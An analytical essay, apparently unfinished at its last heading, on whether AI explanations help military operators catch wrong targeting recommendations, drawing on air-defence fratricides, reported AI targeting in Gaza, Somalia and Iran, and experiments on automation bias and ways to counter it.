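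Patriot, the US Army's main air-defence missile system, tracks objects by radar and classifies them by type, such as aircraft or ballistic missile. On 23 March 2003, a Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado jet returning from Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British board of inquiry, the system had classified the jet as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The jet was descending towards the battery and did not send the radio reply used to identify aircraft, probably because its transponder had failed.

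The Patriot crew had about a minute to decide. Part of their communications equipment had not arrived, so they lacked the wider picture of the airspace that might have shown a friendly jet on its way home. The board also said that the criteria for recognising anti-radiation missiles were too broad for the threat from Iraq because they covered weapons from around the world.

An explanation would have listed the descent and the missing reply. Both had occurred, but a missile would have produced the same list, so the crew would have had little reason to hold fire. They needed to know how often friendly jets also produced that list. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the campaign. If Patriot had mistaken only one sortie in 10,000 for a missile, there would have been about four false alarms, which is a lot when the enemy fires few or no missiles of that type.

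Ten days later, Patriot missiles killed a US Navy pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, in an F/A-18 over Iraq. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, recounts in *Army of None* (2018) that the system showed an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist, probably because of interference between several Patriot radars. The crew was ordered to bring their launchers to "ready". Nobody ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and fired once the launchers were ready.

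An explanation of the false track might have helped if it had shown that no other radar confirmed the missile. But the more serious misunderstanding was about what the launchers would do next. A warning that they would fire once set to "ready" would have addressed it. Level 3 of the SAT model covers such predictions, but heat maps and feature weights don't include them.

The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained crews to trust the software. It also criticised the identification equipment and the lack of a shared air picture, and recommended giving operators more control.

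Similar problems recurred in December 2024, when the cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down a US Navy F/A-18 that was returning to its aircraft carrier in the Red Sea, and fired at a second but missed. Both aviators in the first jet ejected and survived. The Navy's investigation found that the ship's team had mistaken the jets for anti-ship cruise missiles after an attack by Yemen's Houthi forces. The captain had a poor grasp of the situation, and the team did not correct it. The investigators also blamed faults in the ship's identification and data-sharing systems and a lack of joint training with the carrier group.

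Here, a short notice about the equipment might have helped more than an explanation of the classification. The lack of a friendly reply is evidence of an enemy only when the equipment that requests the reply is working. A display showing "no friendly reply, identification system degraded" would have given the captain reason to put less weight on the missing reply. It is much less certain that a tired crew expecting another attack would have acted on the notice. In the infantry experiment with a delayed map, a warning about the delay made no difference.

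In March 2026, during the war with Iran, Kuwaiti air defences mistakenly shot down three American F-15E fighters, according to US Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. All six crew members survived. In its first statement, the command said that Kuwait was under attack from Iranian aircraft, missiles and drones at the time. It did not say what the Kuwaiti operators saw on their screens, so the statement is not enough to judge whether an explanation would have helped.

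### An airliner that was climbing

On 3 July 1988, the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The official inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, found that the ship's Aegis combat system had correct data and the crew misread it. Writers on automation often cite the case as an example of too much trust in a machine, but this finding supports nearly the opposite reading.

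The system's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members reported that it was descending towards the ship and sending a code associated with Iranian F-14 fighters, although one officer suggested that it might be a commercial flight. The military code probably came from another aircraft, on the ground at Bandar Abbas, because an operator had left the identification equipment pointed at the airport after the airliner took off.

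The ship was fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain had 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to shoot. The inquiry concluded that stress, fixation on the task and unconscious distortion of data may have played a major part, and that crew members interpreted what they saw to fit the attack they expected.

Aegis had not recommended shooting at an airliner, so there was no wrong advice to explain. A clearer display of the data might still have helped. To learn whether the aircraft was climbing, an operator had to read successive altitudes from a small screen and compare them. The inquiry recommended an option to show altitude directly on the ship's large screens. An upward arrow next to the track would have been even better, because everyone in the room could have seen that the report of a descent was wrong. This is the strongest case here for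 a transparency display, but that display would show flight data rather than explain a model.

### Twenty seconds for each name

The best-known accounts of AI targeting concern Gaza. Yuval Abraham's 2024 report on Lavender, for the Israeli magazine +972, relied on six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the software scored Gaza residents on how likely they were to belong to an armed group and, at its peak, had marked as many as 37,000 people.

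By their account, the army approved wide use of Lavender's lists about two weeks into the war, after a manual check of several hundred names had found about 90 per cent of them correct. One officer told Abraham that he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to check that the person was a man. Officers did not have to find out why the software had chosen someone or look at the underlying intelligence.

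If the sample's error rate applied to all 37,000 people, about 3,700 of them had no such membership. The officers said some were police or civil-defence workers whose communications resembled those of militants. Others had the same name as a militant or used a phone that had once belonged to one. Checking the person's sex would catch hardly any of these mistakes.

The Israeli military disputes this account. It says it does not use AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one, and that Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of people approved for attack. It also says analysts must examine each target independently and commanders make the final decision. The officers were anonymous and the records are closed, so outsiders can't tell how often 20-second approvals happened. The military may also be describing what its rules required, while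 the officers describe how thoroughly people followed them in the first weeks of the war.

If the officers are right, an explanation of a high score might have listed the person's contacts, recent changes of address and a phone linked to a known militant. The police officer's contacts would have been real, and the list would have looked like a militant's. For the man with the second-hand phone, the list might have exposed the error, because an analyst who saw that the score depended on the phone could have asked who was using it now. But someone would have had to look up the answer. In the civilian experiment with links to sources, people who opened a link spent about two minutes on a single factual question.

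Reviewers were therefore limited more by time than by a lack of explanations. Checking 37,000 names takes about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, and about 6,170 hours, or 771 eight-hour shifts, at ten minutes each. An army could staff that many shifts, so the 20-second reviews, if the account is accurate, reflect a decision about how much checking each life was worth.

The Gospel, a separate system, recommends buildings and other structures as targets. In an earlier +972 report, from November 2023, intelligence sources told Abraham that a target's file stated how many civilians an attack was likely to kill. When a commander knew this number and approved the strike, the deaths did not result from a misunderstanding that an explanation could have corrected. The Israeli military says it strikes only military targets and takes steps to reduce civilian harm. No public record of a particular strike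 shows what the Gospel recommended and what the reviewers knew, so it is impossible to trace an error through the system as the inquiries did for the Tornado and the airliner.

### Before and after Maven in Somalia

Because individual strikes are so hard to trace, Airwars, a group that records civilian harm, compared totals instead. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) counts alleged US strikes in Somalia in the two years before and after Project Maven's computer vision arrived there in December 2017. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the results.

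| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Share of strikes with reported civilian harm | about 1 in 7 | more than 1 in 5 |

Most of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. Deaths per strike rose from 0.39 to 0.52, but even at the earlier rate, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for roughly 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The share of strikes that harmed civilians also rose, from about 9 of 64 to at least 31 of 153, but a difference of that size could easily be due to chance.

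The comparison can't show that Maven caused the rise. Shortly before the software arrived, President Trump declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened a rule requiring near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let officers lower in the chain of command approve strikes, and the military relied more on private contractors. Any of these changes could have increased both strikes and deaths.

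The software may also have had little influence at first, since the special operators in Somalia had it switched off for part of the "after" period. Information about which strikes it contributed to remains classified. A fairer test would compare strikes that used Maven with similar strikes that did not, under the same rules, but only the Pentagon has the records for that.

The Intercept's version of the analysis, *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), makes the more modest claim that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures do support this. A Palantir spokesperson replied that Maven's technology was critical to protecting civilians. The totals don't rule that out, since deaths might have risen even more without the software.

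In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, Syria. About 300 metres away, a farm labourer called Barakat was heading home with two friends. Shabibi, drawing on Katrina Manson's history of Project Maven, reports that the software detected a vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. Both friends died and Barakat lost an arm. The US military rejected his claim that the men were civilians harmed by mistake, and never released the results of a second review.

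If Barakat's account is true, the software correctly identified a vehicle, and people wrongly inferred that whoever was inside was a threat. A heat map would have correctly highlighted the vehicle, but a detector that only recognises vehicles provides no evidence about whether the occupants are a threat, and explaining its output can't add any. The explanation might even have reinforced the error, because operators could have mistaken accurate reasons for classifying the object as a vehicle for reasons to treat it as a target.

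### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli air campaign against Iran, a strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh Primary School in Minab killed 156 people, including more than 120 children, according to Amnesty International's *USA/Iran*. The school stood next to an Iranian Revolutionary Guards naval base. A UN fact-finding mission attributed the strike to a US Tomahawk missile and concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact, according to YAC News' *UN investigators conclude the US committed war crimes* (2026).

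The Minab school building had once been part of the base. Satellite images show a single compound in 2013, but in 2016 a fence separated the school, which had its own entrance, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. A preliminary US military inquiry found that American forces were responsible and had used outdated targeting data, according to press reports cited in Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026). The UN mission said the United States had intelligence that a senior Iranian commander was at the site and did not verify it sufficiently, according to a Reuters report in Ynet's *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026).

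An analyst in the American military recorded the change years before the strike, but others missed the note and the relevant computer systems were not connected, according to a Los Angeles Times investigation summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. The New Arab reports that a source told CNN officials knew within days that the mistake came from "obviously old info". Analysts had been unable to update all the target data before the war began.

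AI's role is less clear. The New York Times (2026) reported in March that investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. It also reported that Anthropic's language model Claude does not directly create targets but works with Maven to identify points of interest. The Decoder, however, writes that Claude suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Even if it did, the school may not have been one of them. Asser Institute's *Three questions regarding the US' strike on the Minab school in Iran* notes that the strike did not necessarily involve Maven's Claude-powered tools, and the sources in Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blame people rather than AI.

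In March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether Maven had identified the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. In May, the head of US Central Command told a House committee only that the attack "correlated" with an American strike (Lotz, 2026, *UN mission finds reasonable grounds to believe U.S. committed war crimes*). In October, Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026) reported that the Pentagon planned to withhold its own report until after the November elections. The published findings establish that old data and poor verification led to the strike, but not whether AI selected the school.

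Whether a person or a model selected the building, the stated reason would probably have been that it belonged to a Revolutionary Guard base. If a model had relied on the database, that explanation would have been faithful. According to Semafor, human reviewers with outdated information would also have had little reason to doubt the target unless they compared old and new satellite images.

An explanation that gave the age of the record might have prompted that comparison. But in the convoy experiment, people caught fewer errors when they also saw a report's age, and a reviewer can't tell from a date of 2013 that someone has built a fence since. The analyst's note, or a recent image beside the old one, would have been much more useful on the reviewer's screen.

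Comparing images would also have been feasible. If each comparison took ten minutes, the 1,000 or so targets of the first day would have required about 167 hours, or 21 analysts working one eight-hour shift. The 13,000 targets of the first month would have required about 270 analyst shifts. The work may have taken longer, since planners keep data on many more sites than they strike and some comparisons need an expert. But planners could have started with sites that had old records and buildings close to civilian areas.

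The Minab case also shows why counting approvals is a weak safeguard. Witnesses told Congress in September that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). If the reviewers all worked from the same old record, a second or third signature would have added almost no protection.

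### When every approval is lawful

Shereshevsky and the legal scholar Yuval Shany argue that AI could still greatly increase destruction even if an army kept its data current and its officers rejected every mistaken target. The law of armed conflict forbids some attacks, such as those aimed at civilians, but it doesn't oblige an army to strike every lawful target. Armies have often held back for moral or practical reasons, or because they couldn't find and process more targets. Software that finds targets faster removes this last limit.

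Under the legal test of proportionality, an officer weighs the expected civilian harm from an attack against its military advantage. The test applies to one attack at a time, so it doesn't limit total civilian harm. If lawful strikes kill an average of one civilian for every five strikes, then 100 strikes a year would kill 20 civilians. Increasing the rate to 50 strikes a day would kill 3,650 a year, even though each strike is as lawful and as carefully judged as before.

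Aviv Kochavi, a former head of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the army used to produce 50 targets a year in Gaza. He said an AI system had produced 100 in a single day, and that the army attacked half of them.

No explanation of a single recommendation addresses this problem. A perfect one would show the officer that the launcher is real, the intelligence is current and the expected harm is proportionate, and the officer would rightly approve the strike. Better explanations might increase the total if they let officers approve lawful targets more quickly.

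Shereshevsky and Shany consider changing the proportionality rule instead. The law could presume that an AI-assisted strike is illegal if the civilian harm exceeds a fixed threshold, or could allow such strikes only against high-value targets. Shereshevsky acknowledges that "high-value" is hard to define. A defender might also exploit the rule by placing more of its forces among civilians.

The Iran campaign is a discouraging example for anyone who argues that striking more lawful targets early may shorten a war and save lives overall. US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help, but almost nine months later Iran was still attacking American forces in the region, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with military victory.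 One war can't settle the question, since nobody knows how it would have gone at a slower pace.

The argument also depends on how an army would behave without the software. Shereshevsky leaves open whether commanders without such systems, in an urban war between bitter enemies, would destroy much less or would strike as widely as their staff could manage.

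## What else helps a human-machine team catch a wrong recommendation?

Several measures make people less likely to accept wrong advice, but most of them take time or make people more likely to reject correct advice. The most promising approach is to direct a team's attention to the recommendations most likely to be wrong. Almost all the evidence comes from civilians working alone, whereas a military recommendation usually passes through several people.

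### From the analyst to the commander

An analyst may see the drone video, the model's confidence and an explanation of the label the model gave a truck, while the commander may see only a line in a target file, such as "launcher, confirmed".

Suppose an analyst reviews ten labels. The analyst is 95 per cent sure of five and 60 per cent sure of the other five, and these estimates are accurate. Each label is more likely right than wrong, so the analyst confirms all ten. On average, about two of them are wrong. A commander who wants to be 90 per cent sure before a strike would approve only the first five, but the file lists ten identical confirmations, so the commander can't tell which five those are. The commander could approve all ten, which would lead to about two mistaken strikes, or approve none and pass over nearly eight real launchers.

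The analyst could pass on a confidence rating with each label. American naval operators who search sonar images for threats on the sea floor already do this, and their ratings influence which assets the Navy sends to confirm or neutralise a threat. The ratings help only if operators are more confident when they are right than when they are wrong.

There is little evidence on how well whole staffs catch errors. The experiments on explanations, transparency displays and stated reliability tested people one at a time. Neerincx, van der Mijn and Barnhoorn identify time pressure, stress and the timing of decisions as influences on individuals in human-machine teams, along with four mechanisms that affect teamwork. Their overview offers planning guidelines but doesn't measure how many wrong recommendations a team lets through.

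### Tired operators and short deadlines

Smith, Kracinovich and colleagues (2025), in *Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing*, tested 36 active-duty US personnel with formal training in the sonar task. They stayed awake for about 24 hours and did four search sessions, the last two at about 12:30 a.m. and 7 a.m. In three sessions, software circled likely targets and the operator accepted or rejected each circle. The one session without circles took place on the first morning or evening, when participants were still alert.

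Alert operators found about as many of the main targets with the circles (79.4 per cent) as without them (78.7 per cent). They accepted 27 per cent of the wrong circles and rejected 22 per cent of the right ones. They took 103 minutes on average with the circles and 89 without, although the evidence for this difference was weak.

Lack of sleep did not noticeably change how many targets operators found or how many wrong circles they accepted. But their average confidence in false alarms rose from 2.11 to 2.46 on a scale of 1 to 5, while their confidence in real targets stayed at about 3.6. A commander who relied on these ratings would have found it harder to tell false alarms from real targets after a sleepless night. Operators also trusted the software less, even though it performed just as well and they used it in much the same way.

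Smith and colleagues did not test tired operators without the circles, so the experiment can't show whether the software protected them from mistakes. Practice may also have hidden some of the harm from fatigue, because the night sessions always came last.

Time pressure was more clearly harmful in other experiments. In *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure*, Tatasciore and Loft gave people either 25 or 12 seconds for each decision in the search-vehicle task. With 12 seconds, people used the aid's advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. Showing the aid's calculations improved accuracy but did not offset the effect of the shorter deadline.

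In *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, accuracy fell from 90.4 to 83.7 per cent under high time pressure, mostly because people missed more targets. An automated aid didn't improve accuracy, which was 86.3 per cent with the aid and 88.3 per cent without it.

### What a team can check in a day

Suppose ten analysts each spend six hours a day checking recommendations. If they receive 5,000 a day between them, the number of targets that the Maven Smart System reportedly processes, they have about 43 seconds for each.

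The table compares four ways to use that time, assuming that 500 of the 5,000 recommendations are wrong. A quick look catches 20 per cent of the errors it covers, a two-minute check 60 per cent and a ten-minute check 95 per cent. Every method also leads analysts to reject 5 per cent of the correct recommendations they check. In the last row, the 1,800 recommendations with the lowest model confidence scores include 300 of the wrong ones.

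| Plan | Recommendations checked | Errors caught (of 500) | Right recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds on every recommendation | 5,000 | 100 | 225 |
| Two minutes each, chosen at random | 1,800 | 108 | 81 |
| Ten minutes each, chosen at random | 360 | 34 | 16 |
| Two minutes each, least confident first | 1,800 | 180 | 75 |

The percentages are invented, and a real unit would have to measure its own. But they show that choosing which recommendations to check can matter more than checking each one for longer. Even with the best of these plans, a small team misses 320 errors. Spending two minutes on every recommendation would take 28 analysts, who would still miss 200.

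Making each check easier could help analysts get through more checks and might also make them more willing to check. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, cite earlier research in which people were more likely to trust a system too much when its output was harder to verify. In their own review of 35 studies, they conclude that explanations are often not enough to prevent automation bias and that designers should encourage people to verify the advice independently.

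### Deciding before seeing the answer

One way to encourage independent thought is to hide the system's answer until operators have given their own. Psychologists call this a cognitive forcing function, a step that interrupts automatic acceptance. According to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026), the idea comes from fields such as medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve the same purpose.

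Buçinca and colleagues tested three such steps in 2021. According to Miller's *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), the steps slightly reduced over-reliance, particularly on wrong recommendations, but did not significantly improve overall performance. People also liked them least. Later results are mixed. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing steps did not reduce the influence of AI advice on judgements of whether psychiatric patients would become violent.

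Part of the problem is that people often give up a correct first answer. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, asked 108 people to choose meals for someone with diabetes, first alone and then with an AI's suggestion. When the suggestion was wrong, people abandoned 94 of their 203 correct first answers. Each person then received one of six further aids, with 18 people per aid. Seeing the AI's confidence improved accuracy, but answering questions meant to prompt reflection on the suggestion did not.

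Hua, Hancock and Carragher (2025) found the same thing with faces. In *Time Pressure Increases Automation Reliance in a Face Matching Task*, 129 online participants decided whether two photographs showed the same person. They saw each pair for 2, 5 or 10 seconds, gave an answer and then saw the answer of a system that was right 92.3 per cent of the time. In 138 of the 774 cases where the system was wrong, participants gave up a right answer for the system's. They did so in 33 per cent of cases where they had called their first answer a guess, but only 7 per cent where they had been "definitely" sure.

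After wrong advice, accuracy fell by 44 per cent of its original level when people had seen the faces for 2 seconds, and by 31 per cent when they had seen them for 10 seconds. This difference was not statistically significant, and the system made only two errors at each viewing time. People also overruled a lot of correct advice. Overall, their accuracy rose from 65.3 per cent before they saw the advice to 78.9 per cent afterwards, but they would have done better if they had always followed the system.

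Neither experiment had a comparison group that saw the advice immediately, so deciding first may still have prevented some errors. But it evidently doesn't stop people from deferring to the advice afterwards.

An army could instead record the first answer and send any disagreement with the system to a second person. If people and the face-matching system made their mistakes independently, they would disagree on about 371 of 1,000 pairs, and those pairs would include about 50 of the system's 77 errors. The second person could find most of the system's errors by checking little more than a third of the cases. The real benefit would probably be smaller, because pictures that confuse a system often confuse people too. Berger, Burton and colleagues note in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy* (2026) that statistically combining independent human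 and AI judgements often gives better results than either alone.

Someone would still have to judge every picture without help, which takes time. The method also suits classification better than search. An analyst can classify a truck before seeing the model's label, but if the software is meant to find the truck in hours of video, hiding its answer would make the software much less useful.

### Evidence for several possibilities

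Miller proposes that decision-support systems often shouldn't recommend an answer. Instead, the operator would suggest possible answers and the system would give the evidence for and against each, an approach Miller calls "evaluative AI". It builds on research suggesting that experts first use intuition to narrow the options and then look for evidence to test them. A recommendation can interfere with this by fixing attention on one option.

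An analyst might ask whether the truck in the drone video is a missile launcher or a drilling rig. The system would show that the raised tube fits both, that a report of a missile unit nearby favours the launcher, and that a drilling company's camp favours the rig. If the system instead labelled the truck a launcher and explained why, it might mention only the tube and the missile unit, and the analyst could confirm both without considering a drilling rig.

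At a talk, only three of more than 100 people preferred an adviser who announces and defends an answer over one who offers evidence about the decision-maker's own ideas. But preferences are weak evidence of which adviser leads to better decisions, since people often like displays that don't improve their decisions.

Removing the recommendation had less favourable results in Gegoff and colleagues' search-vehicle experiment, the closest test in a military-style task. Without the recommendation, students were only one percentage point better at judging whether the system's information was accurate. They chose the right vehicle 85 per cent of the time instead of 89, and their correct decisions took about a second longer. Extra information about the vehicles improved their choices only when it came with a recommendation.

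This is only a partial test of Miller's idea. The display showed scores for two vehicles, not arguments for and against each one, and the recommendations were right 82.5 per cent of the time, so following them usually gave the right answer. Miller intends the method for infrequent, important decisions that people have time to explore. It might suit a commander considering one strike near a school, but it would be too slow for an analyst with thousands of labels to review.

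### Warnings and practice

A system could also monitor its users and warn them when they seem to trust it too much or too little. In *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025), people doing the search-vehicle task received such warnings, with instructions to take their time and check the display carefully. The warnings did not help them use the advice more accurately.

An earlier drone experiment, *Calibrating Trust in Autonomous Systems in a Dynamic Environment*, had more encouraging results for warnings of this kind. Its 70 online participants either inspected roads for potholes themselves or left the job to the drone. The difference between the tasks may explain why the results differed. A general warning can help someone decide whether to use a system under the current conditions, but it doesn't identify which of the system's recommendations is wrong.

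Practice with feedback could teach people to recognise those cases. Berger and colleagues reanalysed 74 studies, comparing each human-AI team with whichever did better alone, the human or the AI. When people saw explanations but never learned the right answers, the teams performed 0.31 standard deviations worse than the better of the two. When they also learned the right answer after each case, the teams performed 0.30 standard deviations better, although the range of uncertainty included no benefit.

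Only 10 of the 74 studies gave this kind of feedback, and none randomly assigned people to receive it or not, so other differences between the studies may explain the result. Feedback also doesn't ensure that people catch errors. Students in the search-vehicle experiments learned after every mission whether the aid had been right, but the detailed display still didn't make them reject more wrong advice.

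Practice could focus on cases where a system tends to fail. Berger and colleagues cite an experiment by Rieger and colleagues (2025) in which explaining an AI's weaknesses improved the performance of people working with it. An army could show analysts decoys, drilling rigs and snow-covered vehicles that its detector had misclassified, mixed with correct detections so that analysts don't learn to reject everything. It would have to do much of this in exercises, because feedback from real operations is slow and incomplete. If an analyst rejects the label "launcher" for a truck and nobody looks at the truck again, the analyst never learns whether the label was correct.

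### Making the check worth the effort

People may also accept wrong advice because checking it isn't worth their while. Holstein, Hemmer and colleagues (2026), in *When Thinking Pays Off*, show how this can happen even when people know exactly how accurate they and the AI are. In their model, a person accepts the AI's answer when

P(AI right) ≥ P(person right) − λ / (γ + β)

Here λ is the effort of solving the problem, γ is the reward for a right answer and β is the penalty for a wrong one. If the reward and the penalty are both 1 and the effort is 0.2, the last term is 0.1, so an analyst who would be right 85 per cent of the time working alone would accept advice that is right only 75 per cent of the time. β is the penalty the analyst feels, which may be far smaller than the harm to the people in the truck.

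The researchers tested bonus pay as a remedy on 180 online workers, who had five minutes to classify up to 30 distorted pictures. The workers could accept the AI's answer or choose their own. One group earned the same for any right answer. Another earned a bonus for every right answer they chose themselves, and a third earned a larger bonus only on pictures where the AI's confidence was low. The maximum pay was the same for everyone.

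| | No bonus | Bonus on every picture | Bonus when AI is unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted the AI's answer outright | 50.5% | 13.0% | 19.9% |
| Right answers, all pictures | 64.3% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
| Right answers, pictures that people classify better | 49.9% | 48.2% | 57.3% |
| Pictures completed (of 30) | 25.4 | 26.9 | 23.6 |

The targeted bonus helped most where the AI was weak, but people completed about 7 per cent fewer pictures and reported more mental effort. They also became less willing to accept the AI's answer outright on pictures where it was better than people. The bonus on every picture encouraged cheating. Some participants admitted choosing to solve a picture themselves just to collect the bonus, then giving the answer the AI had already shown them.

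Higher stakes had a similar effect in the search-vehicle experiment by Loft and colleagues, but they also raised people's workload.

Soldiers don't earn a bonus for each label, and Holstein and colleagues expect their method to be harder to apply where people have fixed salaries, must decide at once or learn the outcome much later. But a headquarters could change what it rewards. If it assesses analysts by the number of targets they process, the time they spend on careful checks lowers their rating. The headquarters could instead plant known errors among the recommendations and assess analysts by how many they catch and how many correct recommendations they reject.

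### Systems that decline to answer

All these measures depend on someone noticing the error, but a system can keep some wrong recommendations from reaching anyone by withholding those it marks as doubtful. In the earlier example of 100 launcher labels, 20 were wrong, and the system marked 15 of those as doubtful, along with 5 correct ones. If it withheld the doubtful labels, operators who accepted everything they saw would act on 5 mistakes instead of 20. They would also miss the launchers with the 5 correct labels unless someone looked for them.

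Tatasciore and colleagues provide the closest evidence, from a test of confidence labels. The doubtful label made people more willing to reject advice, whether it was right or wrong, and they took longer to decide. If the aid had withheld the doubtful advice, people would have had to choose a vehicle unaided, and the experiment didn't test that for those missions.

The display also has to show when the system has withheld an answer. If the yellow box disappears, an analyst may assume that the model found nothing suspicious. A box marked "unable to classify" would show where a person needs to look. It would not help with the five wrong labels that the model gave with high confidence, and operators might check those less carefully once they learned that the system withholds its doubtful answers.

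## Should militaries require AI recommendations to be explained?

Militaries have good reasons to require AI systems that testers and investigators can examine and explain, but the case for showing the operator an explanation with every recommendation is much weaker.

The simplest argument for requiring explanations is that commanders should not use force on a recommendation unless they have good grounds to believe it, and that an explanation provides those grounds. Hardly anyone disputes the first premise, but people disagree about whether explanations provide such grounds, and to whom.

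### Access for the buyer

Lindelauf and Meerveld (2025), two researchers at the Dutch defence ministry's data science centre, argue in *Building Trust in Military AI Starts with Opening the Black Box* that a defence ministry must understand how its AI works to make sure that it is safe, ethical and serves the ministry's strategy. But suppliers often keep their methods secret to protect a competitive advantage, or skip the work of making them explainable. A ministry that buys off the shelf may therefore get a system it can't judge. They suggest a contract that keeps the system closed to the market but lets trusted government partners audit it. The ministry would also need enough in-house experts to understand what it was buying.

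Their research on mission planning shows what such access could reveal. Some planning methods use a Gaussian process, which estimates the outcome of untried options from the options already tried. It usually assumes that small changes in a plan lead to small changes in the outcome. But moving a flight path by one kilometre might bring it within range of an air-defence battery. Explaining a proposed route in terms of fuel and time would not reveal that assumption. An auditor who knew the method could look for the assumption and test routes near the edge of the battery's range.

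Access doesn't guarantee understanding, since nobody can work out how a large network will behave by reading its weights. Lindelauf and Meerveld concede that even for object detection, explainability often degrades when the data change. Explanations may therefore be least dependable in new terrain, where a buyer most needs them. The argument for access still holds because an auditor can also run tests. But it doesn't settle what operators should see, which Lindelauf and Meerveld treat as an open question that needs military expertise.

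### Can an explanation replace experience?

Tomsett and colleagues make the best case for showing explanations on the operator's screen. In a hastily formed coalition, an analyst may have to use an ally's software for the first time, on data unlike its training data. Users normally learn from experience where a system tends to fail, but here they have no time for that, and every decision has high stakes. The software therefore has to give them this information case by case, using explanations to show what the model has learned and uncertainty estimates to show what it hasn't.

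The estimate should distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from the situation. If haze hides the difference between a launcher and a drilling rig, more training pictures won't help. Epistemic uncertainty comes from gaps in the model's training, for instance when the training pictures included no vehicles of that type. An analyst who knew which kind of uncertainty was present could ask for a closer picture if the problem was haze, or for a human expert if the vehicle was missing from the training pictures.

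This is a proposal rather than an experimental result. Tomsett and colleagues concede that estimates of epistemic uncertainty are hard to check because they depend heavily on assumptions built into the model. The skin-lesion experiment came close to testing the combination, since all participants saw a heat map and a score for how familiar the image was to the model. But it had no comparison group without them, so it can't show whether they helped.

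The philosopher Nathan Wood takes nearly the opposite view in *Explainable AI in the military domain* (2024), arguing that an explanation is of little use to someone who doesn't already know the system well. He compares an opaque AI system to a dog. He can tell apart six kinds of sniffing by his own dog, Buddy, and knows that faster, more frantic sniffing means Buddy is sure there is food nearby and is trying to find it. A stranger who heard this explanation would have to ask, "Faster and more frantic than what?" Military dog handlers can't read their dogs' minds, but they can usually predict what the dogs will do. Wood wants armies to train dedicated handlers for particular AI systems in the same way.

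Wood also doubts that an explanation can be both short enough for combat and complete enough to expose a mistake. He cites the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's example of two heat maps for the same photograph of a dog. One map shows the evidence for the label "Siberian husky" and the other shows the evidence for "transverse flute", yet the two look remarkably similar. A person who saw only the husky map might think that the label was well supported.

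He also worries that explainability could become a "check box", with armies giving explainable systems to people who are barely familiar with them. He gives no evidence that this has happened, but armies would have an incentive to do it if adding a heat map is the easiest way to comply with a rule.

Whether an explanation can replace experience probably depends on what it describes. An analyst can't learn anything from a heat map without knowing what the maps usually look like when the model is right and when it is wrong, so Wood's objection applies. An analyst can understand a reason such as "potential roadside bomb on the current route" without that background. In the convoy experiment, people new to the software caught far more errors when they saw reasons like that.

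The dog analogy has weaknesses too. A handler works with one dog for a long time and usually finds out when it has made a mistake, while an analyst who rejects a label may never learn whether the truck was a launcher. If the Pentagon fields new models within 30 days of their release, analysts will also keep having to work with unfamiliar ones. Wood's approach suits a weapon that one crew keeps for years better than it suits the Maven Smart System, which has 100,000 users.

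### Are officers any more transparent?

*Trust but Verify* (Perry, 2026), a US Air Force officer's paper on language models, sets out a case against transparency. Officers often act on intuition, fatigue or fear and construct tidy reasons afterwards, and nobody expects them to explain their decisions by describing their brain activity. Armies still trust officers who perform well, so it seems unfair to expect more of a machine. Stopping to question a model in the middle of a fight could also be fatal.

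But armies do ask people for reasons when there is time. A commander can ask an intelligence officer where a report came from and whether anyone has confirmed it, and software could often answer those questions too. An officer with poor judgement also affects only one headquarters, while a fault in a model can simultaneously affect every headquarters that uses it. The argument from speed is persuasive for an incoming missile, but not for a building that has been in a target database for years, like the school in Minab.

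Perry doesn't fully accept the case against transparency either. Elsewhere, he writes that military leaders must understand why a system recommends something as well as what it recommends. He reconciles the two views by distinguishing fast operations, when commanders would have to rely on earlier vetting of the model, from training, testing and later review, when explanations would help. His example is Operation Eagle Claw, the failed American attempt in 1980 to rescue hostages in Iran. The review that followed needed a credible record of how people had made their decisions but didn't need access to their brains.

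### Advice that nobody understands

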